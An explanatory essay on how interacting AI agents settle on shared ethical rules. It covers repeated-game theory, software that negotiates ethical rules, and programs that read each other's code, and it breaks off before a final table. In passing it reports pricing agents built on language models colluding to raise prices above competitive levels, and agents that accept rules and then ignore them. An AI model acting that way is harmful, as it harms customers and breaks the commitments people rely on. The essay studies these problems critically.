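# Controlling and predicting the ethical principles that interacting AI systems agree on

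## What it means for machines to agree on ethical principles

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in machine ethics have tried to make such systems behave acceptably, and most have worked on one agent at a time. But agents also meet other agents, often from other makers, and may settle on shared rules of conduct that none of their designers wrote. An agreed principle here is a rule that interacting agents come to follow, by explicit agreement or by mutual adjustment. Making each agent behave well does not determine which principle the group will follow.

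Suppose an elderly woman has two care robots. One, from a medical-device firm, manages her medicines. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an early advisory program with similar rules. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that might save her life, the program advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. The other robot, from a different firm, keeps the woman company, and its makers have promised to keep her conversations private. One evening she tells the companion robot that she has stopped taking her antibiotic.

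Both firms have done their work properly. The medicine robot would respond well if it had the news, and the companion robot keeps confidences, as its makers promised. But what happens to the woman depends on a rule for passing information between the two robots, and neither specification contains one. The companion could report everything medical, nothing, or only what threatens her life. Each option is defensible, and the woman, her daughter and her doctor might well disagree about which is best. Nallur writes that it is an open question which norm should take priority when agents differ, and that getting autonomous agents to agree on even a single norm has proved hard.

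The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the wider phenomenon "distributed morality" in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012). The term covers good or bad actions that result from interactions that are each morally neutral or too slight to matter. He compares it to knowledge split between people. If one person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has it, and another knows only that it is not in the garage, together they know that Jill has it, though neither knows it alone. Floridi's positive examples include a British bank's charity credit cards, which raised £3 million for Oxfam between 1994 and 2007 from pennies per purchase. In the woman's home, an infection might go untreated because one robot keeps a secret and the other relies on its own records.

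Floridi traces the idea to his work with J. W. Sanders. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that something can count as a moral agent without free will or mental states, provided that it responds to its surroundings, can change its state unprompted, and can change the rules that govern those changes. This use of "moral agent" is contested, but one can judge a group of machines by its effects on people without accepting it or supposing that the machines mean well or ill. Judging by effects leaves the hard question of who is responsible for a harm when every local step was innocent. Floridi took up that question later in *Faultless responsibility*.

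### Bargains, conventions and imposed rules

The two robots could come to share a rule in several ways, and it matters which.

Two AI systems might agree on a rule by bargaining. One proposes, for example, that a companion AI will report any missed dose of a prescribed medicine and nothing else, and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer. Once they agree, the rule has a text and a definite starting time.

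A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, and it can form without anyone proposing it. Perhaps the companion robot at first reports all sorts of things, and the medicine robot wakes the woman for a check after each report. The companion responds by reporting only what looks serious, and the medicine robot, which now receives few reports, treats every one as urgent. After some weeks, the robots have a policy on medical confidentiality that an engineer could find only by watching them.

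A rule can also come from outside, whether from the family, a platform that both robots run on, or a regulator. It is a stretch to call this "agreement". *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) distinguishes regimentation, in which designers build the permitted interactions into the machinery, from regulation, in which they state the norm and leave the agents to satisfy it or not. The agents have something left to agree to only under regulation, and the rule on paper may then differ from the rule in use. The paper therefore also separates prescriptive norms, which state what an agent ought to do, from descriptive norms, which record what agents normally do. A descriptive norm can become prescriptive, for example when a family notices the robots' habit, likes it, and writes it down as a binding rule.

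A designer might hope both to control and to predict which principle the agents settle on. Control is the ability to change the outcome in a direction chosen beforehand. Prediction means stating, before the agents interact, which principle they will settle on, or how likely each candidate is. The maker of the companion robot may foresee that its robot will adopt the principle of the other firm's machine, which floods its partner with urgent requests, but have no way to prevent this. The maker may also have some control without being able to predict each outcome. For example, it might know that a certain change in its software makes privacy-friendly conventions more common across thousands of homes, but not know what any one pair of robots will do.

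### Why rational agents can settle on different rules

It is tempting to think that sufficiently rational agents would find their way to the right rule, or at least to the same one. Game theory gives a fairly precise reason to doubt it, and the reason fits into a small example, the prisoner's dilemma. (In the original story two suspects each decide whether to inform on the other.)

Suppose each robot decides every evening whether to spend some of its time on the other's task or work only on its own. Each maker scores its robot on how well it does its own task. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and refusing to help "defecting". The first number in each cell is the first robot's score.

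| | Second robot cooperates | Second robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| First robot cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First robot defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first robot scores more by defecting, whatever the second does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the second helps, and 1 instead of 0 if the second defects. The same is true for the second robot. So if they play once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another, and switching from mutual defection to mutual help raises both robots' scores from 1 to 3.

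Robots that share a house meet again the next evening, and this changes the calculation. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each robot gives to the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for patience, or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Suppose both robots follow this strategy: help as long as both have always helped, and after any defection refuse for ever. A robot that keeps helping collects

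3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

A robot that defects today collects 5 now and 1 in every round after that, which comes to 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiply both totals by (1 − w), and helping is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible as well, because once both robots refuse, neither gains by being the only one to help. (It does matter that the robots know of no last round. If they knew one, they would defect in it, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

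The threat that supports equal cooperation also supports other rules. Suppose both robots help on odd evenings and only the second helps on even evenings. The scores then alternate between (3, 3) and (5, 0), averaging 4 for the first robot and 1.5 for the second. The second robot does badly, but 1.5 is still more than the 1 per round it would get forever after rebelling. Its temptation to rebel is strongest on odd evenings, when it could take 5 at once and complying would bring 3 now and 0 the next evening. It complies if 3/(1 − w²) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which holds once w reaches about 0.84. Equal cooperation requires less patience, but agents with enough patience can sustain either rule, as well as the mirror image in which the first robot averages 1.5.

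Pareto-optimality does not rule out the lopsided pattern. No mixture of the four outcomes raises the second robot's average above 1.5 without lowering the first robot's below 4. The robots therefore face a bargaining problem, a situation with several Pareto-optimal outcomes that the agents rank differently. Payoffs of 3 and 3 have a higher total than 4 and 1.5, but preferring them for that reason assumes that the total matters. A formula that scores an outcome for the whole group, such as this sum, is called a welfare function, and the payoffs do not determine which one to use.

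The folk theorem generalizes this point. If players meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds, then any pattern of average payoffs they can jointly produce is sustained by some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can force on it. In the robots' game that minimum is 1, because a robot that always defects never scores less. Permanent mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. Rationality alone therefore doesn't determine which principle the agents settle on. It has to be determined by something else, such as the order of events, the way the agents learn, or a choice somebody made about their surroundings.

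The theorem describes which rules agents can sustain once they follow them, but not how they come to follow them or how often. Real learning agents may arrive at only a few of the possible rules, and it takes experiments to find out which. Still, the theorem makes prediction look hard, because knowing that the agents are competent and patient eliminates very few possibilities. Control may be more promising, because where many rules are stable, a modest push early on could determine which one the agents adopt, and their own incentives would then keep them following it.

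The difficulty can also arise when agents share a goal. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical earthquake after which agents for a humanitarian charity, two national governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid. All four share that goal, but the charity's agent favours distribution by need, each government's agent puts its own citizens first, and the company's agent considers cost and contracts. Each may be serving its principal faithfully. The paper recommends looking for Pareto-optimal plans, then using well-defined metrics to choose among them. Most of the ethical decisions fall in that second step, and somebody has to choose the metrics.

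### Where to put the ethics

Researchers disagree about where designers should intervene. The oldest approach is to write ethics into each machine. One practical argument for it is that a manufacturer controls only its own product. Nallur also thinks people will more readily trust an agent if they know that moral principles constrain it. One technique is a "governor" module, which checks each plan against a list of rules before the agent may act. Researchers have also used model checking, a mathematical method for testing every state a system could reach, to prove that an autonomous aircraft picks the plan with the fewest ethical violations.

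Such guarantees cover only the situations that the designer thought of. Nallur criticizes rule lists for this, and also model checking, which assumes a single foreseen context. Other agents are especially hard to foresee because they adapt. The payoff table shows another problem. A robot hard-wired always to help scores 0 against a partner that never helps, and the partner has no reason to change.

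In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) use a story about fishing boats to illustrate how AI agents interact. A hundred boats leave a harbour, a radio warning reports whales, and 90 turn back. The other ten go on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that aligning each agent individually does not make predictable. They expect such swarms because a collection of aligned agents need not make an aligned collective, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents. In the story, nothing penalises the ten boats, which an institution would change. Bariach and Law call work on single models essential, and want an equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents meet.

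Other researchers would let ethical rules emerge from interaction between machines. Their argument also starts from the limits of designers' foresight. If designers cannot anticipate what their machines will encounter, the machines will have information that the designers lacked, and the rules they form can suit local conditions. Nallur and Collier take this approach in their proposal for software that negotiates ethical rules while it runs. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, discuss the possibility of an "algorithmic society" whose agents regulate themselves, and ask how far its norms would match those of the human society around it.

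To some extent, emergence is what happens if nobody intervenes. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect a vast economy of trading agents to arise spontaneously and to be "highly permeable", meaning that its effects would spill over into the human economy. The folk theorem does not guarantee that the resulting rules would be fair. Cooperation between agents can also be harmful. Carichon and colleagues cite an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on language models came to charge above competitive prices. For the sellers, this is the 3, 3 outcome in the table, but the table omits the customers, who pay the higher prices. Carichon and colleagues also list other dangers, such as groupthink and deference to a dominant member, but the evidence for these comes mainly from studies of human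 groups, so they are better read as hypotheses about machines than as findings.

The remaining position is to design the institutions around the machines. Munindar Singh and his co-authors have worked on this the longest. Their unit of analysis is the sociotechnical system, which includes people and organisations, the software that acts for them, and the norms that bind them all. Chopra and Singh call the study of single agents "ethics in the small" and their own programme "ethics in the large". They observe that driving schools drill pupils in mundane norms, such as keeping both hands on the wheel, rather than teaching grand dilemmas. They also discuss Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, in which Jean Valjean steals bread for his sister's starving family, and they fault the society that left him only bad choices.

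Applying the method to the two care robots would mean bringing together the woman, her family, her doctor and both manufacturers, asking what each of them values, and writing norms to match. One norm might authorise the companion robot to report missed doses and prohibit it from passing on anything else without consent. Chopra and Singh divide governance into three parts: designing the norms, checking whether everyone behaved as expected, and revising the norms based on what happened. Revision matters because agents can comply with every norm and still produce a bad result. In their example, a driverless car manufacturer listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements, which breaks no stated norm but clearly violates the passengers' privacy.

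*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri, Singh and colleagues, 2020) adds that the whole system needs an "ethical posture" distinct from that of any member. The posture might be egalitarian and keep disparities between stakeholders small, or utilitarian and maximise the total. In the robots' game, both postures favour equal helping. If the 5 in the table were raised to 7, the egalitarian posture would still favour equal helping, but the utilitarian one would favour one robot always helping the other for nothing, because that would give the largest total. The robot that gets nothing would have no reason to keep helping. Murukannaiah and colleagues aim at prediction as well as control, and want to use formal verification and simulation to work out the effects of a set of norms in advance. However, their paper is a research agenda, and they concede that agents with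 real autonomy may violate any norm.

This position is the most persuasive of the three about where the missing rule should come from, but it moves the bargaining problem from the machines to the stakeholders, who also rank the possible rules differently. Murukannaiah and colleagues would have the stakeholders negotiate, with each offer consisting of a complete specification of the system, but the folk theorem's lesson applies to people as much as to robots. Someone would also have to convene the negotiation. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer an arrangement closer to that of financial and other markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. His test is whether a person harmed by an outcome across many agents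 can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The woman with two robots from two firms cannot count on that, because each firm can change its own machine but neither has authority over how the two interact.

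## Software that negotiates ethical rules while it runs

The makers of the two care robots could equip them to negotiate the missing rule. Several groups of computer scientists have proposed software that reaches explicit agreements of this kind.

### Rules that survive a tournament

*Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) contrasts "ethics by design", where a designer knows the right behaviour beforehand and builds it in, with "ethics by agreement", where agents develop standards through repeated interaction. The paper starts from David Hume's account of morality, in which people learn good from bad through approval and disapproval rather than by deduction. Such standards differ between human societies, and Nallur and Collier expect those of machines to differ too. Machines could negotiate their standards through explicit proposals, whereas human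 societies bargained over theirs implicitly.

Each agent in the scheme has three abilities that ordinary evolutionary simulations leave out. It can simulate the consequences of an action before taking it. It can recognise an agent it has met before, even in a different game. It can also propose a rule of behaviour for a particular situation. The other agent then accepts or rejects the rule through a negotiation protocol.

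The agents play a tournament of different games, because an ethical standard should hold in more than one kind of situation. A tournament might consist of 100 rounds of the Minority Game, in which each player picks one of two sides and the less crowded side wins, followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, 40% of the players use tit-for-tat (cooperate at first, then copy the partner's last move) and the rest play at random. During a game, each agent adjusts its strategy using its own learning method. Between games, the agents bargain over rules, and the rules they accept bind them in the next game. Agents that do well reproduce, with occasional mutations.

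If a rule persists across repeated games, it joins the agents' code of conduct, which is a set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. For example, the companion robot might propose to report a missed dose only when missing it is dangerous, provided the medicine robot stops asking about anything else. The two would then interact over other matters, such as who uses the only charging point, and the rule would become part of their code if both kept doing well under it. Agents can have different codes. A code that most agents hold and that lasts through a tournament counts as the ethics of their society.

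Nallur and Collier report no results because the software was still in progress. They also make the strong assumption that an agent never breaks a code it has accepted. Citing the folk theorem, they write that a social contract is stable only if the other parties can easily punish anyone who deviates, but their tournament does not test this because its agents cannot deviate. A rule could survive the tournament and then collapse as soon as one firm sold a robot that accepts rules and ignores them. The scheme needs a way to make promises binding, which the paper does not provide.

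They concede that designers would not know in advance which code the agents will settle on, but they suggest running the process as a step in software engineering, before anyone deploys the system. This would amount to a forecast, and its accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated partners resemble the real ones. The codes reflect each agent's capabilities and negotiating strength, so a simulation with weaker partners than the real ones could well predict the wrong code.

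Nallur and Collier also foresee that the agents might settle on a code that people find unacceptable but that is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers that behave differently cannot displace it. They propose grammatical evolution, which evolves programs according to a formal grammar. Designers would write the grammar so that it cannot generate forbidden codes, which would give them control only over what they can describe beforehand. A grammar could easily exclude a rule for selling the woman's conversations to advertisers. Excluding a rule such as "no questions after nine in the evening" would be harder, because the rule is harmless unless a doctor prescribes a dose for ten.

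### Fixed limits and negotiable preferences

A group of software engineers in L'Aquila, Italy, focuses on separating what agents may negotiate from what they may not. They use Floridi's term "hard ethics" for the rules that law and other authorities lay down, and his term "soft ethics" for the moral preferences that people may legitimately hold within those rules.

*Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* (Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which two driverless cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, compete for the nearest parking space at a hospital. The hard ethics are traffic law, which is public. Each passenger's own principles are private, and the car stores them as a ranked list called an ethical profile. The cars exchange offers, and each checks the offers it receives against its passenger's profile. If every option violates some principle,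 the car looks for the least serious violation. If the cars can't agree on an offer, they follow only the hard ethics.

Even if a passenger supplies a complete ranking of ethical principles, what the car should accept also depends on its negotiating tactic. One tactic protects the passenger's most important principles first. Another minimizes the number of principles violated, even if an important one is among them. The choice of tactic is part of the negotiating software.

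In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to systems with many stakeholders. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must follow aviation safety rules and airspace regulations, but how it balances data quality against the privacy of nearby residents and the disturbance to wildlife is negotiable. Because the right balance may change with the season or the place, they propose that designers leave "empty slots" for ethical preferences. Designers would specify how the system gathers preferences, detects conflicts between them and applies the fixed limits, but not what it should prefer. The paper is a research agenda and offers no concrete solution.

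On this account, legislators, regulators and safety authorities set the boundary. In practice manufacturers would set some of it too, because somebody has to turn a statute into a constraint that a program can check, and the law does not cover everything. For example, when the group's own robots fail to agree, they apply "hard ethics", such as first come, first served. That rule is sensible for a queue, but it is a programmer's choice rather than a law. Autili and colleagues also point out that the negotiation itself raises ethical questions, such as who takes part, who speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves, and how much each side must disclose. Somebody has to answer at least some of these before the machines start negotiating.

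### Two robots and one lift

In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into working software and ran it on real robots. In their main example, Alice and Bob are crossing an airport in wheelchairs, each with a robot guide. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly and his flight is about to board. Both robots reach a lift with room for only one passenger and robot.

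Alice and Bob have each used a phone app to grade, from 1 to 5, how strongly they feel that they should give way to people in various conditions. The grades can differ from place to place. These are Alice's:

| Give way to people who are | At the airport | In hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 2 | 2 |
| Injured | 3 | 4 |
| In an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| Travelling with a pet | 2 | not applicable |
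| Seriously ill | not applicable | 3 |

They have also ticked the conditions that apply to themselves. A robot that receives an offer calculates

U = (its own user's grades for the other person's disclosed conditions) − (its own user's grades for that user's conditions)

and gives way if U is greater than zero. Bob's robot opens by disclosing that he is elderly. On Alice's grades this is worth 2, while her own conditions, the injury and a fear of flying, are worth 4 together. So U = 2 − 4 = −2, and her robot refuses. It replies that Alice is injured, and Bob's robot refuses in turn. Bob's robot then adds that he has an emergency. Now U = (2 + 5) − 4 = 3, Alice's robot gives way, and Bob takes the lift.

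Each robot discloses one more condition per round but never shares its grades. If both run out of conditions without agreeing, the default rule applies.

The designers made an ethical choice when they decided to add up the grades, and a user who fills in the app may never learn of it. By Alice's airport grades, an elderly person with a pet scores 4 and goes ahead of someone with only an injury, who scores 3. Memon and colleagues proposed ranked lists in 2023, and under those, a tactic that puts the most important principle first would favour the injured person.

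For the trial, the researchers invented ten users and drew up their profiles from 17 possible preferences and 27 possible conditions. They ran all 45 pairings four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario, and the four repeats always gave the same result. The robots agreed in 35 of the 45 pairs (77.8%) at the airport and 33 (73.3%) in the hospital. For 16 pairs, the result differed between the two scenarios. Alice and Bob had fuller profiles in the trial than in the worked example. Their robots reached no agreement at the airport, and in the hospital Bob's robot gave way.

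The negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average. In a stress test with 100 preferences and 100 active conditions per user, they took about 11.5 seconds on the robots' own computers, but none of the invented users had more than eight active conditions.

Before the runs, one researcher wrote down the expected outcome of every pairing, and a second checked the list. Every run matched it. These were real predictions, but easy ones, because the procedure involves no chance and the researchers had both profiles. The match mainly shows that the software implements the formula correctly. A manufacturer would not have its customers' private profiles, let alone those of another firm's customers, but it could perhaps survey users to estimate how often each kind of claim would win.

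No real users took part, which Memon and colleagues list as a limitation. They plan experiments on whether people would accept such a system. It is also unclear how well people can express their morals as grades. In a doctoral thesis at the University of L'Aquila, Memon (2025) proposes a tool that would generate questionnaires and build the profiles from the answers.

### The Jiminy advisor

Conflicting principles can also arise within a single machine. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a moral adviser for machines that must answer to several stakeholders. A program called an "avatar" argues on behalf of each stakeholder. As *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains, the machine may have to decide too quickly for the stakeholders to discuss the matter themselves.

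In the paper's example, a house with cameras and air sensors detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana in a place where this is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and each supplies norms. The adviser combines these norms with what the house has observed to construct five arguments:

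- A, from the parents: do not call the police, because this is bad behaviour, parents should hear about bad behaviour, and once they know, it is for them to handle.
- B, from the law: call the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law and the police should hear about illegal behaviour.
- C, from the manufacturer: do not call the police, because the firm should do good to its customers and protect their privacy unless the law requires otherwise.
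- D, from the teenager: if the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that it is illegal.
- E, from the house's own observations: the smoking is recreational.

Arguments A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict, and B and C attack each other for the same reason. D attacks the step in B from smoking to illegality. E attacks D's assumption that the purpose is medical.

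A formal rule then determines which arguments can be accepted together. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. The adviser looks for acceptable sets that are not part of a larger acceptable set. Here it finds two, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. E belongs to both because nothing attacks it, and D belongs to neither because nothing defends it against E.

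Sometimes the facts alone determine the conclusion. Without E, nothing would attack D, D would defeat B, and {A, C, D} would be the only surviving set, so the house would not involve the police and would not have to weigh any values. With E, the rule leaves two sets with opposite conclusions, and the adviser has to choose between them.

It does this by ranking values. Each norm has values attached, which the example ranks from highest to lowest as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health. B involves legality and health. A and C together involve all the values except legality. Liao and colleagues consider two ways to compare such sets. Under the "democratic" comparison, a set does at least as well as its rival if, for every value in the rival, it contains one that ranks at least as high. {B, E} wins because it includes legality, the top value, so the house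 calls the police. The "elitist" comparison looks only at the lowest-ranked value in each set, which is health in both cases, so the result is a tie.

If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic comparison would give the opposite result, and the house would tell only the parents. Nothing in the logic favours one order over the other. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given and expect certification authorities to supply it, although users might set it for systems that can do little damage. The argumentation helps show what the conflict is about, but in this example people chose both the ranking and the method of comparison that determine the decision.

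*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al., 2023) describes a system that ranks stakeholders only as a last resort. Jiminy first checks whether the relations between the arguments already resolve the dilemma. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms. In the smart home, for example, the manufacturer's norm makes an exception for legal duties, so if the law's norm imposes such a duty on the house, combining the two removes the manufacturer's objection. If the conflict remains, Jiminy applies rules that state which stakeholder takes precedence in which context.

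Jiminy reconciles the stakeholders of one machine but does not negotiate with other machines. Some of it would still work for the two care robots. Their makers could write down norms and exceptions in a shared vocabulary, and the family could get an explanation of any decision as a list of arguments and what defeated them. Two robots with the same arguments, facts and ranking would reach the same decision unless there was a tie.

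The two systems are unlikely to have the same facts and ranking of values, though. Only the companion robot knows about the antibiotic. If it shared that fact so that both could run the calculation, it would break the confidence before the calculation had determined whether it should. The companion's maker would also presumably rank privacy higher than the medical firm would. Liao and colleagues suggest that a further layer of argument could settle the ranking, but that layer would need its own rule for choosing between surviving sets of arguments.

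### Who gains from the bargaining

Fixed limits give designers and regulators control. If the law requires the companion robot to report dangers to life, the robots cannot agree that it will report nothing. The regulator can know this without predicting how they will negotiate, but every robot must obey the limit, including those from other firms. In the airport example both robots come from the same imaginary company, and in the trial both ran the same software, so the results provide little evidence about robots from competing makers.

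Within the legal limits, the outcome depends partly on each robot's bargaining power. Suppose the law allows the companion robot to report either every missed dose or only the dangerous ones. The medicine robot would do its job better with full reports, but the companion has little reason to concede because it can stay silent about minor lapses if the talks fail. If the medical firm added a sensor to the pillbox, the medicine robot would no longer depend on those reports, and the companion would have much less bargaining power.

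Whoever sets the default rule, which applies when negotiation fails, therefore has considerable influence over the outcome. In the robot trial, the default would have decided 10 of the 45 pairings at the airport and 12 in the hospital. Those robots ignored the default while negotiating. A robot that took it into account would refuse every offer if it had reached the lift first, because the default of first come, first served already gave it what it wanted.

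The scheme also relies on honest users. Alice's robot uses only her own grades to decide whether to give way. If she gave injury a 5 and everything else a 1, Bob's age and emergency would count for 2 against at least 5, and her robot would refuse. Bob's robot has no access to her grades, so it would still give way to her whenever it would have before, and she would get the lift at least as often as with honest grades. Ticking conditions she does not have would also help her. The robots read flight details from the boarding pass, but they rely on the user to report an injury or a fear of crowds. If everyone graded selfishly, robots would rarely give way, and the default rule would decide most cases.

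Memon and colleagues describe their negotiation as collaborative rather than adversarial, and it may work well among people who want to be considerate. Even then, if two very generous users each thought the other should go first, the robot that received the first offer would give way, so the outcome would depend on which robot made that offer. In the trial, changing which robot opened never changed the result.

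Jiminy can also be manipulated. Liao and colleagues observe that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage. For example, a family that had read the manufacturer's norms could write an exception to the one it disliked. The researchers suggest that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, might help make the procedure fair.

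## Programs that read each other's code before they act

In the negotiation schemes above, each machine withheld some information from the other, such as its user's grades. Suppose instead that the two care-robot firms withhold nothing. Each publishes its robot's complete code and promises not to change it, and each robot reads the other's code before it acts. It is surprisingly hard to predict what such programs will do, even when they are five lines long and anyone can read them.

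Open-source game theory is the study of games between programs that can read each other's code. One of its basic ideas, program equilibrium, comes from a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Two designers each submit a program to play a game on their behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then outputs a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither designer could score higher by changing only their own program.

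### Cooperating only with an exact copy

When the care robots play the prisoner's dilemma once, defecting always scores more than cooperating. Suppose both firms submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both robots then cooperate and score 3. If one firm submits a different program, the other firm's robot defects, and the firm that switched scores at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though there are no later rounds in which to punish a defector.

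Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and credit it to Howard and McAfee, who wrote before Tennenholtz. Its behaviour is easy to predict but fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect against an otherwise identical copy if one of them has an added comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. If two firms wrote the same rule in different programming languages, their programs would never cooperate. A firm could give its robot a list of acceptable partners, but its engineers would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

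Letting agents read each other's code also does not determine which principle they will follow. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a folk theorem for programs, which is like the one for repeated games but needs only a single encounter. The lopsided split of 4 and 1.5 is possible here too. Each firm could submit a program that checks whether its partner is one particular program. If both checks pass, the second robot always helps and the first tosses a coin to decide whether to help. A firm that switched programs would get at most 1. So an outsider cannot use the theory to predict which programs the firms will submit. Predicting what two given programs will do is a narrower problem.

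### Cooperation by proof

A less fragile program would base its choice on what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could simulate the other program, but if both do this, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, instead tries to prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it can prove this and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

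When FairBot meets another FairBot, each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation fits this rule, and mutual defection seems to as well, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that they cooperate.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. For any sentence A, if such a system can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true", then it can prove A. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove the quoted statement for every sentence, yet it can do so only for sentences that it can prove anyway. For most sentences this is a limitation, but some predictions come true because somebody has proved them, and the theorem provides a way to prove them.

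Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two separately written FairBots. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. The code of the two programs shows that if B has a proof, A is true, and that if A has a proof, B is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of the combined sentence "A and B" provides a proof of each part.
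4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Nothing here requires the two texts to match. The programs can be in different languages, and they can even use somewhat different axioms.

### Two mirror-image programs

FairBot has unlimited time to look for proofs, which no real machine has. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the search to proofs of at most k characters and study two programs:

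- The cautious program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".
- The trusting program searches for a proof that the other program will defect against it. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. They call it CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection".

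When proofs are limited to k = 10 characters, the trusting program cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the other program will defect. When k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when two copies of the cautious program meet. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, some 95% predicted defection. This is the natural guess because the search for a proof seems to fail. Proving that the other copy cooperates apparently requires proving that it proves that the first copy proves something, and so on without end. By the same reasoning, two trusting programs would cooperate.

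They were wrong, because two cautious programs cooperate and two trusting programs defect if k is large enough. For the cautious pair, let p be the sentence "the cautious program with limit k cooperates with its copy".

1. Suppose that p has a proof of at most k characters. The program checks every text up to that length, so it finds the proof.
2. A cautious program that finds this proof cooperates. So if p has a proof of at most k characters, p is true.
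3. Line 2 follows from the code alone, so the proof system can prove it, and can do so for every k at once.
4. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length now applies. Once k passes some threshold, p has a proof that fits within k characters.
5. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

Line 4 is the main step. The proof of the limited theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a short enough proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ has such a proof. The system can verify that proof and combine the result with Ψ to prove that both programs cooperate. By line 2, they then do cooperate. So if Ψ has a short enough proof, both programs cooperate. This conclusion is Ψ itself, so the argument has proved Ψ, and cooperation follows. Because Ψ refers to itself, the argument doesn't need an endless series of proofs about proofs.

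This depends on the proof being short. Critch and colleagues assume that the system can write the number k in roughly log k characters, as ordinary decimals do (a trillion takes 13 digits). They also assume that the system can prove a given proof valid in at most a constant multiple of that proof's length. The argument mentions k but doesn't go through every text of up to k characters, so its length grows far more slowly than k and fits within k characters once k is large enough. The theorem gives no figure for how large that is. Searching through texts in alphabetical order would also take impractically long, although a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost at once.

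The proof for the trusting pair is the same, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped in all five lines. A proof that the programs defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both defect. The result depends on which prediction the programs act on. In the care robots' game, two trusting programs score 1 each and two cautious ones score 3 each. Many readers wrongly expect the trusting program to cooperate more easily, because it never defects against a cooperator.

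A designer who knows the theorem has a good deal of control over the outcome, because it depends on what both programs search for. Critch and colleagues also conclude that a human institution about to open its inner workings to a partner should first move from a policy like the trusting program's to one like the cautious program's.

Two programs can also cooperate when each can prove only that the other will probably cooperate. In this probabilistic version, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

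### Pairs of different programs

The table shows what happens when the cautious and trusting programs meet each other and two simple programs, for large k. The program named at the start of each row makes the first move listed.

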